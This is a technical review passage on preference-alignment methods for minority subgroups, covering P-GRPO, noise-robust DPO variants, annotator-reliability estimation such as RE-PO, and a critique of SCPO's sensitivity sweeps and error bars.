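*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes P-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts rewards for each group without giving any group more weight. It modifies the other GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which a "group" is a set of responses that the model generates to one prompt. Standard GRPO subtracts the set's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the set's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely.

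P-GRPO instead uses the running mean and standard deviation of all rewards from a cluster of users with similar preferences. Suppose a cluster's rewards have a mean of about 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and four new responses receive 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45. GRPO gives the first response −1.4 because its reward is the lowest of the four, while P-GRPO gives it +0.5 because its reward is above the cluster's mean.

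The paper's stated motive for P-GRPO is that GRPO favours majority preferences. Its formula makes this less obvious, because all the responses in a set are for the same user, so subtracting their mean reward already removes that user's tendency to give low rewards. P-GRPO adds a record of how well the model has usually served the cluster.

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on predicting which film a user would watch next. With an eight-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.9% under GRPO to 75.7%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters of users narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 points, so most of the gain was shared across clusters. Elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of 63.8% and 65.8% for what seems to be the same comparison. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain.

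P-GRPO avoids the runaway weights of GR-DPO because a cluster with persistently low rewards gets a lower baseline. But it needs a reward that is already accurate for each group. In the film task, the reward came from what users watched. A developer tuning for a subgroup would have to learn the reward from the same few preference pairs, and normalizing the output of an overfitted reward model would not correct the overfitting.

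### When each choice is defensible

Size reweighting makes sense if the groups' labels are about equally reliable and the developer has decided that every group should count equally. The smallest group also needs enough people for individual errors and tastes to average out, and seven annotators are too few no matter how much weight they get.

GR-DPO is defensible when one model has to serve several groups and a bad result for any of them is unacceptable. The developer should first use repeated labels to check that the groups have similar flip rates, and should choose the stopping point using held-out people from each group. If a group's loss stays high after its training accuracy has levelled off, giving it more weight is probably a mistake. The developer should find out whether the group's labels are noisy or its members disagree before training further.

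For groups as small as PRISM's, shrinkage is the safer default, since most of what people want from a chatbot is probably similar across countries. Shrinkage is a poor choice when a small group has a well-documented preference that differs strongly from the majority's. In that case, the developer should collect more labels on that preference or weaken the penalty for it. BA-DPO suits the narrower task of removing a bias that the developer can name and measure in each response, and P-GRPO suits tasks where a trustworthy reward for each group already exists.

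## Losses that assume some labels are wrong

Weighting a pair or a group changes how much its labels count but still treats each label as correct. A developer can instead choose a loss that allows for incorrect labels. The simplest such losses assume that every label in the dataset has the same probability, ε, of being flipped. Others use estimates of how reliable each annotator or label is, and these estimates can confuse unusual preferences with careless labeling.

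### Using a known flip rate

Label smoothing treats every label as having a probability of 1 − ε of being correct. For a pair with margin *m* (βΔ in DPO), the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is lowest when σ(*m*) = 1 − ε, so the target margin is ln((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 0.2 the target is ln 4, or about 1.39, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The limit is a loose one. At β = 0.1 the policy reaches it at Δ = 13.9, when the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are about a million times what they were under the reference policy. (IPO's target at the same β is Δ = 5.)

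Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing introduces a bias of its own. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and ε = 0.2. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, which is what DPO would fit. Smoothing mixes in reversed labels a second time and fits 64%, even further from the truth. Robust DPO, their alternative, subtracts the reversed label's loss instead of adding it:

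$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, so in the example it recovers the 90%.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, the bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor is 1.67 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4, so reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels takes about 2.8 and 25 times as many pairs, respectively. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that does not vanish with more data.

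Robust DPO is riskier when each pair has only one label. Its loss on a pair is the ordinary DPO loss minus *m* × ε/(1 − 2ε), so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, with no lower limit. The table compares the three losses at ε = 0.2. The pull is how strongly a pair pushes its margin up, before multiplying by β.

| Loss | Fitted probability when 74% of labels favour A | Pull at margin 0 | Pull at margin 3 |
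|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Under robust DPO, the gradient weight on a mislabelled pair never drops below a third. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction on these pairs, and they rely on the correct labels to outweigh them. But a large network trained on a few hundred pairs can memorize each label separately, so the correct labels may not outweigh the wrong ones.

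Their main experiment avoids this problem. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 for DPO on the noisy labels and 0.83 for label smoothing. The correct labels in this dataset easily outweigh the errors because they all follow a single rule, that positive reviews are better.

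Later comparisons of robust DPO with ordinary DPO are mixed. When Cao and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on data without added flips, robust DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.3%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary DPO. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped between 10% and 30% of labels at random and gave robust DPO and label smoothing the true flip rate. Against a model trained with DPO on clean labels, robust DPO won 45.3% of comparisons on average, ordinary DPO 40.7% and label smoothing 36.8%. Robust DPO seems to help when the flips are random and the developer knows how many there are.

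### Guarding against an uncertain preference

DPO-PRO treats the probability that people prefer one response to another as uncertain, without assuming a flip rate. It minimizes the loss under the least favourable probability in a plausible range. Because it treats only this probability as uncertain, not the mix of prompts and responses, it is less conservative than methods that allow for changes in the whole dataset.

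A simplified version, in which the probability can lie anywhere within δ of an estimate *q*, shows the effect. The loss changes linearly with the probability, so the worst case just adds a penalty on the size of the margin:

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m) + \delta\,|m|.$$

If *q* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the best margin is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, instead of 1.39 without the penalty. If *q* = 0.6, the best margin is zero, so the model learns no preference between the two responses. The penalty limits the damage from wrong labels but could also remove a real preference that 60% of a subgroup share. It also requires a sensible estimate of *q*, which one label per pair cannot provide.

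### Why the flip rate changes after filtering

A flip rate that a developer measures on the whole dataset is wrong for the contradicting pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the annotators flip 25% of labels and really disagree with the majority on 20% of pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Wrong labels | Error share | 1/(1 − 2 × error share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 2 |
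| Agreeing | 650 | 50 | 8% | 1.2 |
| Contradicting | 350 | 200 | 57% | −7 |

Suppose the developer keeps only the pairs whose labels contradict the majority and applies robust DPO with ε = 0.25. The loss then adds 0.5 to the gradient weight of every label, although most of the labels are wrong. Setting ε to the true error rate of 57% is no better, because the formula requires a rate below one half. Above that, the correction changes sign and pushes the model against every label. The model would return to the majority's ranking even on the 150 pairs where the annotators really disagree with the majority.

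Label smoothing fails less severely. With ε = 0.25, its target margin is 1.1 in favour of the recorded choice, and with ε = 0.57, it is 0.29 in favour of the rejected response. In each case, the target is the same for real disagreements as for labelling errors.

A single error rate can't describe the filtered data, because the remaining labels are all wrong where the annotator agrees with the majority and all right elsewhere. Choosing ε by cross-validation, as Chowdhury and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve this, because the held-out contradicting labels contain the same errors.

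The flip rates from the study with ten crowdworkers imply that between 18% and 56% of the contradicting pairs in SCPO's data are mislabeled. At 18%, the correction would multiply the estimation error by about 1.6, and at 56% it would not work. A developer using either loss should therefore apply it to all of the subgroup's pairs, before any filtering.

### Finding wrong labels by their loss

If errors are concentrated in some pairs, finding those pairs would be better than correcting every pair equally. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why they are hard to find with the DPO loss. Random flips pull the best-fitting probability towards one half, as in the drop from 90% to 74% above, which narrows the gap between the losses on correct and wrong labels.

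Their theorem gives a condition under which a mislabelled pair is sure to have a higher loss than a correctly labelled one. The model's probabilities must be within

$$\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2}\,(P_1+P_2-1)$$

of their best-fitting values, where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of people who prefer the better response in each pair. If both shares are 60% and the flip rate is 30%, the model has to be within four percentage points. A model partway through training is unlikely to be that close, and by the end of training it may have memorized the errors.

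ROPO uses a loss that gives a pair less influence on training when the model strongly contradicts its label. It alternates between training and dropping a fixed fraction of the pairs, those with the highest losses. With 40% of labels flipped artificially, the model's win rate fell by at most 4%. In pooled data, though, a small subgroup's distinctive labels also have high losses, so ROPO would drop them along with the errors.

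### RE-PO and the reliability of annotators

RE-PO (Cao and colleagues) weights each recorded label by *w*, the estimated probability that it is correct, and the reversed label by 1 − *w*. Every annotator's reliability, η, starts at the same value, which is 0.9 in the main experiments. With each batch of pairs, training moves η a tenth of the way towards the average *w* of that annotator's labels in the batch.

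The net pull towards the recorded label is *w* − *p*, where *p* is the model's current probability for that label. If η is above one half, *w* is larger than *p*, so the model still moves towards the label, although only slightly if the model strongly disagrees with it. For the pair about learning Japanese, with *p* = 0.002 and η = 0.8, the pull is about 0.006, compared with 0.998 in ordinary training. If η falls below one half, the pull changes sign and the model learns the opposite of what the annotator chose. By this formula, a low *w* reverses the direction of training only if the method has also judged the annotator worse than chance, although Cao and colleagues describe a low *w* as enough.

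The estimated reliabilities provably converge to the true ones if the model already matches the true preferences perfectly. In a test with simulated annotators, each annotator was a copy of a dataset labelled by GPT-4o, with noise added to some copies. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely. But the test took GPT-4o's original labels as the truth, so no simulated annotator had different preferences.

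MultiPref is a harder case because its 227 annotators are real people. RE-PO gave less weight to a tail of them with both Mistral and Llama models, whether the starting reliability was 0.80 or 0.99. Mistral's win rate rose from 28.8% with DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO, and Llama's rose by 4.4 points. The gains were similar when a second language model was the judge. Cao and colleagues call the annotators in the tail noisy because these people's labels were systematically inconsistent with the model's preferences, but that would also be true of people with consistent minority tastes.

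### Penalized weights for each pair

Luo and colleagues don't need to know who labelled a pair. Their method, reliability-weighted DPO, gives each label its own weight *w* and assumes that the annotator's recorded choice had probability

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

A weight of 1 trusts the label, a weight of one half ignores it, and a weight of 0 reverses it. With one free weight per pair, the model could explain any label by calling it wrong, so the method charges a penalty for distrust. Writing *u* = −ln *w*, the penalty is

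$$\lambda u - \frac{u^2}{2a} \;\text{ for } u\le a\lambda, \qquad \frac{a\lambda^2}{2} \;\text{ for } u>a\lambda.$$

The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps most weights at exactly 1, and then levels off, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite. The constants λ and *a* set how steep the rise is and where it ends.

Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. Before each weight update, the method divides the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation. In the language-model experiments, a pair kept its full weight on the first pass unless the model contradicted the label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. A contradiction of two standard deviations would reduce the weight to 0.66. With these settings, no weight could fall below 0.54, so the method could almost ignore a label but never reverse it.

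Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true preferences and which labels were flipped. With random flips, the average relative error was 0.38 for their method, 0.41 for robust DPO and 0.63 for ordinary DPO. In another simulation, they flipped 5% or 10% of labels, choosing only pairs with a clear preference, and counted which pairs each method flagged as suspicious:

| Method | Flipped pairs flagged | Clean pairs wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
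|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Mean-shift regression | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |

PLC-DPO blends each label with its reverse according to the model's margin, and mean-shift regression adds an adjustable offset to each pair. Both found nearly all the flipped labels but also flagged many clean pairs. Trimmed regression, an older technique that discards the labels that fit worst, was slightly better than reliability-weighted DPO at identifying flipped labels. All the methods used a validation set with clean labels, which a developer working with a subgroup would not have.

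The flags were much less accurate with a real language model. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 pairs with up to 30% of labels flipped. Their method flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the clean ones. With 10% of labels flipped, about three in four flagged pairs had correct labels.

Even so, the trained model beat one trained with DPO on clean labels in 53% to 55% of comparisons at every flip rate. PLC-DPO did equally well, although it was no better than chance at applying its corrections to flipped pairs rather than clean ones, so the gain probably doesn't come from finding the errors. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. They may help mainly by limiting how strongly the model fits labels that contradict its predictions.

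### When the outnumbered annotator looks unreliable

Adaptive-DPO is designed to suppress minority tastes, but methods that estimate annotators' reliability can do so by accident. Suppose 90 annotators always prefer hedged answers to direct ones, ten always prefer direct answers, and nobody makes a mistake. The table follows an idealized version of RE-PO that starts from the ordinary pooled fit and completely refits the model and all the reliabilities in each round.

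| Round | Reliability of the 90 | Reliability of the 10 | Fitted probability of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 | above 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | below 0.001 | above 0.99 |

The ten annotators start with the same estimated reliability as everyone else, and theirs falls only because they are outnumbered. After the second round it is below one half, so the loop treats their labels as evidence for the hedge. Ordinary pooled training would still have given their choice a probability of 0.1.

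The labels would fit equally well if the ten were always right and the 90 always wrong. Luo and colleagues describe the same symmetry in their model, where reversing every label and every weight leaves the likelihood unchanged. Their method chooses between the two explanations by starting from the ordinary fit and adding a penalty for each label it treats as wrong, which favours whichever side has more labels.

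Most minority annotators agree with the majority on many questions, so RE-PO would not estimate their reliability to be so low. Suppose someone shares the majority's preference on 80% of pairs and consistently disagrees on the rest. If the model confidently predicts the majority's choice on every pair, this person's estimated reliability will be about 0.8. A careless annotator who shares the majority's tastes but flips 20% of labels will get about the same estimate. RE-PO therefore discounts both annotators' labels in the same way, even though all of the first person's labels are correct.

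More data does not remove this problem, because RE-PO defines an annotator's reliability as how often they report the one true preference. If the majority's preference is treated as the true one, a low score for a minority annotator is correct by that definition.

In one simulation, Luo and colleagues concentrated the flipped labels on pairs with a high value of one feature, to represent an annotator bias unrelated to the true preference. This pattern resembles a minority preference more closely than random flips do. Their method had the lowest average error of those they compared, 0.53 against 0.67 for DPO. If the feature had instead been something a subgroup cared about, the same result would mean the method had removed part of the subgroup's preference.

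MultiPref could provide a partial check on whether annotators in the low-reliability tail are careless or share a taste. If they share a taste, they should often make the same unusual choices, whereas careless annotators should agree with one another no more than chance and the majority's preferences would predict.

The experiments with these losses measure classifier rewards, win rates according to a language model or reward model, and errors relative to a single simulated preference. None measures accuracy for a subgroup of annotators, so the gains do not show that a method preserves minority preferences. A method could improve on all of these measures by removing those preferences.

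### Estimating reliability within the subgroup

A developer can avoid some of this by fitting the model and the reliabilities on the subgroup's pairs alone. If eight of ten members prefer direct answers and two prefer hedged ones, direct answers become the consensus. This suits a developer who wants to learn shared preferences, but it may still discount smaller groups within the subgroup, such as the two who prefer hedged answers. It also cannot remove mistakes that most members share, such as those caused by skimming long responses.

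The starting model matters even when all the data comes from the subgroup. Suppose the developer starts from a majority model that gives the direct answer a probability of 0.05. The table compares the idealized loop on all the subgroup's pairs with the same loop after a filter removes the pairs whose labels agree with the majority. In the unfiltered data, all ten members agree with the majority on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, eight members choose the direct answer and two choose the hedge. The filter leaves only the eight members' labels for the direct answer.

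| Round | Fitted probability of the direct answer, all pairs | Contradicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

When training uses all the pairs, the eight members' estimated reliability stays high because most of their labels match the model's predictions. Their labels on the other pairs therefore carry enough weight to overcome the model's initial preference. Filtering the data to keep only the pairs where their labels contradict the model removes the evidence that they are reliable. The loop then rates all eight as unreliable and returns to the majority's ranking, even though no label in the filtered data supports it.

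Cao and colleagues acknowledge that RE-PO could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, and they always started with strong instruction-tuned models. Even a strong general model may be the wrong starting point on questions where the subgroup disagrees with the majority. A safer approach is to train first on all the subgroup's pairs with an ordinary loss, and to start estimating reliabilities only when the model predicts the subgroup's held-out labels better than the majority model does. Too much initial training would let the model memorize the wrong labels, which would then look reliable.

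### What repeated labels change

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately reversed labels can be detected when each pair has only one label. If a label is equally likely to be reversed or not, and the pair's true score difference *d* is known, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + *e*^|*d*|). For a difference of 1.08, the size of the gap in the death-penalty pair, that is 25%. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of *n* pairs requires differences of at least about ln *n*, which is roughly 6 for 350 pairs. They add that recovering an individual pair's reliability, when it lies between always right and always wrong, requires repeated labels or some further assumption.

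If annotators label some pairs twice, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability without relying on the model. The consistent minority annotator would make the same choice both times on every pair, while the careless annotator, who flips 20% of labels, would do so on about 68% of pairs. With ten repeated pairs, the careless annotator would have only a 2% chance of matching on all of them, so the developer could usually easily tell apart the two people whom RE-PO could not distinguish.

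The developer can fix each person's reliability at this estimate, so that disagreeing with the model no longer lowers their reliability. If there are only a few repeats per person, it would be better to shrink the individual estimates towards the subgroup's average, or to use that average as ε in robust DPO on the unfiltered pairs.

Repeated labels keep the ten annotators in the pooled example from losing their influence, but the pooled model still does not serve them. With every reliability fixed at 1, the loss reduces to the ordinary loss, and the model still favours the hedge by nine to one. The ten would need their own model, or one that takes the user's group as an input.

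## Sensitivity tests: varying the settings and checking the gain

Every method so far has settings the developer must choose, such as a filter threshold, a weighting temperature or an assumed flip rate. Retraining with different values shows where overfitting begins and whether a gain depends on one lucky value. Oh and colleagues varied SCPO's filter threshold τ and weighting temperature *T*, with OpenAssistant as the majority model, and published every country's score at every setting. These scores are detailed enough to test whether SCPO serves a country better than ordinary fine-tuning does.

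### Varying the filter threshold

Lowering τ from 0.9 to 0.5 removes pairs on which the majority model agrees with the subgroup. Below 0.5, the filter also removes pairs on which the two disagree only mildly. The table gives averages over the seven countries at *T* = 1. The last column is calculated from each country's scores on the two tests.

| τ | Training pairs kept | Full test | Contradicting test | Agreeing pairs |
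|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 61.27% | 20.76% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 61.93% | 22.25% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 63.73% | 28.98% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 62.47% | 31.40% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 60.98% | 36.87% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 57.83% | 42.99% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 54.72% | 49.35% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 49.76% | 51.02% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 45.55% | 53.70% | 40% |

The contradicting score rises all the way down the table, while the full score peaks at τ = 0.7 and then falls by 18 points. Agreeing pairs outnumber contradicting ones by about 1.4 to 1 in the test data, so the full score drops unless each point lost on agreeing pairs brings a gain of at least 1.4 points on contradicting ones. Lowering τ from 0.9 to 0.7 gains 8 points on contradicting pairs and loses 2 on agreeing ones. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 gains another 8 but loses 10. Overfitting to the contradictions therefore starts to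 outweigh the benefit at around 0.7.

At τ = 0.2, the two partial accuracies add up to about 100%, the same as a model would get by reversing the majority model's choices on random pairs. At τ = 0.1, they add up to only 94%, which means the tuned model reverses the majority more often on pairs where the subgroup agrees with the majority than on pairs where it disagrees.

Each subgroup model starts as a copy of the majority model, so one that had learned too little would still get nearly all the agreeing pairs right. The drop to 40% at aggressive thresholds means the model learned a great deal from one-sided data, although Oh and colleagues attribute the low scores to insufficient training data. They also describe SCPO as robust for τ between 0.1 and 0.9, but it does worse than the majority model without subgroup training (58.55%) at the four lowest values and beats ordinary fine-tuning (62.12%)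 only at 0.6 and 0.7.

### Varying the weighting temperature

A higher *T* makes the weights more equal, so contradictions with a large disagreement gap have more influence. These runs all used τ = 0.7, and the table shows seven of the eleven temperatures.

| *T* | Full test | Contradicting test | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60.26% | 18.57% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61.48% | 23.12% | 89% |
| 1.0 | 63.73% | 28.98% | 88% |
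| 1.1 | 63.84% | 31.21% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 63.41% | 30.55% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 62.28% | 34.86% | 81% |
| 4.0 | 60.57% | 37.91% | 76% |

Varying *T* produces a similar but weaker pattern. As *T* rises from 1.1 to 4, the model gains 7 points on contradicting pairs and loses 11 on agreeing ones. It beats ordinary fine-tuning at every temperature tested from 0.8 to 2, so the choice of *T* matters less than the choice of τ.

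New Zealand is an exception, with its best full score (63.23%) at *T* = 4. Oh and colleagues suggest that strong down-weighting discards useful information for this country, which would happen if more of its large-gap contradictions were real preferences. Consistent with this, ordinary fine-tuning, which gives every pair full weight, beat all the main versions of SCPO in New Zealand with both majority models. However, the same ten or twelve people supplied the test labels each time, and the score at *T* = 4 is only about four pairs better than the score at 1.5, out of roughly 359. With seven countries and eleven temperatures, it would not be surprising for one country to peak at the end of the range by chance.

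### A random subset of the same size

Filtering changes both how many pairs the model trains on and which ones. To separate the two effects, Oh and colleagues trained models on a random 58% of each country's pairs, the share that SCPO's filter keeps at τ = 0.7, and weighted the pairs in the same way. These models scored 60.26% on the full test, compared with 63.73% for models trained on the filtered pairs. Models trained on the filtered pairs did better in every country except South Africa.

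Both versions scored about 88% on agreeing pairs. On contradicting pairs, the random subset scored 20.64% and the filter 28.98%. Choosing pairs with the majority model therefore improved accuracy on contradicting pairs with almost no loss in accuracy on agreeing pairs, which is the paper's best evidence that the filter helps.

This is weaker evidence for SCPO as a whole, because the weights put the random subset at a disadvantage. They reduce contradicting pairs to about 21% of the total weight, and the filter brings that back up to about half by removing agreeing pairs. Part of the filter's benefit may come from undoing some of the weighting. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses neither the weights nor the filter, beat the random subset by almost two points. A random subset without weights would have been a cleaner control.

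The paper's claim that SCPO is up to 280% more data-efficient than training on all the pairs appears to be based on Tülu 3, for which the filter keeps about a third of the data. But with Tülu 3, combining filtering and weighting did worse than the untrained majority model, which needed no subgroup data.

### Six models for Chile

Oh and colleagues also trained six versions of Tülu 3 for Chile, with different combinations of filtering, weighting and learning rate, and plotted each version's score on the full test against its score on the contradicting test. The filtered models did well on the contradicting test and badly on the full test. Oh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and say the goal is to score well on both.

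The same trade-off would appear among models that had learned nothing about Chile. Tülu 3 contradicts 36.4% of the Chilean test labels. A model that reverses its choice on a random share *r* of pairs would score

$$\text{contradicting} = r, \qquad \text{full} = 63.6\% - 27.3\% \times r.$$

As *r* goes from 0 to 100%, the full score falls in a straight line from 63.6% to 36.4%. A model has learned which labels depart from the majority only if its score lies above this line. The plot uses logarithmic axes, which make the line look curved and the comparison harder. The learning rate also varied between the models, so the plot can't isolate the effect of filtering or weighting.

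SCPO's best published average for Chile with Tülu 3 is 64.07%. That is 0.4 points, or about two test pairs, better than the untrained model.

### Survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA

Oh and colleagues report their largest average gain over the majority model in how closely the scores match each country's survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives this similarity by country. GPO (group preference optimization) is an earlier method that adds a module to a language model to predict a group's preferences.

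| Country | Majority model | GPO | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.04% | 83.16% | 92.57% |
| Australia | 82.10% | 82.78% | 81.76% |
| Mexico | 83.97% | 83.42% | 92.53% |
| Canada | 82.85% | 83.73% | 91.87% |
| Average | 82.99% | 83.27% | 89.68% |

The selection of countries favours SCPO. South Africa is not in the dataset, and Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO in those countries on PRISM, although the tuned version of SCPO had won in Israel by 1.9 points. Among the four remaining countries, SCPO made the match slightly worse in Australia. The comparison also lacks an ordinarily fine-tuned model, so the gain could also come from training on PRISM by any method.

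The other three countries all end up at about 92%, so training may have changed all three models in the same way, perhaps by changing the scale of their scores. In one survey question, 79% of Chileans approved of the United States restoring relations with Cuba, 8% disapproved and 13% gave no opinion. Suppose a reward model's scores match these shares exactly when softmax converts them to probabilities. Tripling every score would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the predicted approval to 99%, and the similarity would fall from 100% to roughly 70%. Training that shrinks overconfident scores can likewise improve the match without teaching the model anything about Chile.

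A simple check would be to compare the Chilean model's scores with Mexican and Canadian answers. If it matched those about as well as it matched Chilean ones, the gain would not be specific to Chile.

### How much data is behind each score

The published percentages imply test sets of about 122 pairs for Mexico and 462 for Chile. The untuned majority model's Mexican score of 51.64% is 63 out of 122, which leaves 59 contradicting pairs. Every Mexican score on the contradicting test in the two sweeps is a multiple of 1/59, which is consistent with that count. The same check works for Chile.

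Oh and colleagues say they averaged the random-subset results over three random samples, but with these inferred sizes, all 14 percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct pairs. An average of three runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so the published figures may come from a single run.

For a score *p* on *n* independent pairs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 4.3 points for Mexico and 2.3 for Chile on the full test, and more than 6 for Mexico on the contradicting test. The real uncertainty is larger because about ten people supplied each country's pairs. If each person supplied *m* pairs and the results on any two of those pairs have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Chile has almost 50 pairs per test participant, so even a correlation of 0.05 would raise its standard error to about 4.2 points.

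Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the size of this correction varies widely. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, but added only 10% on another benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The error bars in the SCPO paper show how much the score changes when training uses a different random seed, and don't include the uncertainty from having so few test participants.

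The gain of "up to 7 points" in the SCPO abstract matches the result for Mexico, where the default version scored 67.65% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.93%. This difference is about eight pairs, and it shrinks to three pairs with the tuned settings.

With OpenAssistant, the tuned version beats ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1.3 points across seven countries. With Tülu 3, the best version (weighting alone) gains 0.15 points. Each country has different test participants, so the spread of the seven OpenAssistant gains indicates how reliable their average is. The gains range from −0.3 points in New Zealand to 2.5 in Canada, and the 95% interval for the average is about 0.1 to 2.5. This is modest evidence of a real improvement, as long as the choice of settings did not inflate the gains. With the default settings, the average gain is 0.6 points and the interval is −2.1 to 3.3.

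### Settings chosen on the test participants

The tuned settings are at or near the peaks of sweeps that Oh and colleagues scored on the test participants, so the tuned scores are probably too high. As a partial check using the country-level scores, one can take each country in turn, pick the setting with the best average in the other six, and look up its score in the country left out. The best τ is always 0.7, so that choice doesn't depend on any single country. The best *T* is 1.0 or 1.1, depending on which country is left out, and the left-out countries average 62.9% instead of the published peak of 63.84%, which reduces the gain over ordinary fine-tuning to about 0.8 points. This check doesn't correct for other decisions that may have relied on the test scores, such as the choice of learning rate.

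The sweep is also inconsistent with the main results. The run at τ = 0.5 and *T* = 1 uses the default values, but its average is 60.98% instead of 62.72%, a 1.7-point gap that is larger than SCPO's average gain over ordinary fine-tuning. For Israel, the two scores are 59.15% and 64.32%, although the reported spread between seeds is only half a point. Either some other setting was different, or results vary more between runs than the error bars suggest.

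### A fairer comparison

A developer should choose all settings on validation participants, or by cross-validation when the subgroup is small, and score the test participants only once. Competing methods need equally thorough tuning. SCPO's sweeps covered 19 combinations of τ and *T*. Ordinary fine-tuning has neither setting, so a fair comparison would tune its learning rate and number of steps to the same extent.

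The comparison should also include a model trained on people from every country. *PEBS* (2026), which introduces a way to adjust reward models to individual raters, started from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on pooled PRISM data. That model scored 64.00% on pairs from 278 new participants. Judging by this score, pooled training may do about as well as tuning for a country, although SCPO used a different test set.

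Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with real users in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare four models blind. Participants preferred the opening response from a model tuned to their own earlier ratings in 31.8% of trials, and from a model tuned on everyone's ratings in 28.5%. They chose the untuned model's response in 22.0% of trials, and the response from a model given a description of them in its prompt in 17.7%. If tuning for an individual adds so little to pooled training, tuning for a country may not add much either.

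Response length could also explain a gain. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and controlling for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. A developer should check that a subgroup model's gain also holds on pairs whose responses have similar lengths.

Once the models are trained, the developer should compare them pair by pair. Let $D_i$ be 1 if only the new model matches the label on pair *i*, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average, $\bar D$, is the gain in accuracy. Miller gives a standard error for such paired differences that allows for grouping:

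$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{people}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{person}}(D_i-\bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up each person's deviations before squaring them, so the standard error grows if the new model tends to do better for some people and worse for others. Pairing the two models' results usually makes the comparison more precise, because both models tend to make errors on the same pairs.

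Resampling by person gives a similar estimate. The developer repeatedly draws the same number of people at random, with replacement, keeps all of each person's pairs, and recalculates the gain. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind. Both approaches are unreliable with only ten people. A paired *t*-test on each person's average gain is safer, but with so few people it will rarely detect a small improvement.

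The spread of SCPO's gains between countries suggests that individual gains have a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 9 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, a developer would need roughly 30 to 160 test participants from the subgroup. Kirk and colleagues budgeted about £10 per participant for PRISM, so 100 more people would cost around £1,000. Finding them may be harder than paying them. During PRISM's recruitment in 2023, its crowdworking platform had 1,943 eligible people in Mexico but only 272 in Israel.

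The developer should also train each method with several seeds. Averaging over seeds reduces random variation from training, but it doesn't make up for having too few test participants. The extra runs also allow a null test like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which compares two samples from the same model. The developer would compare ordinary fine-tuning with itself under different seeds. If the procedure often finds a gain, its error bars are too small.

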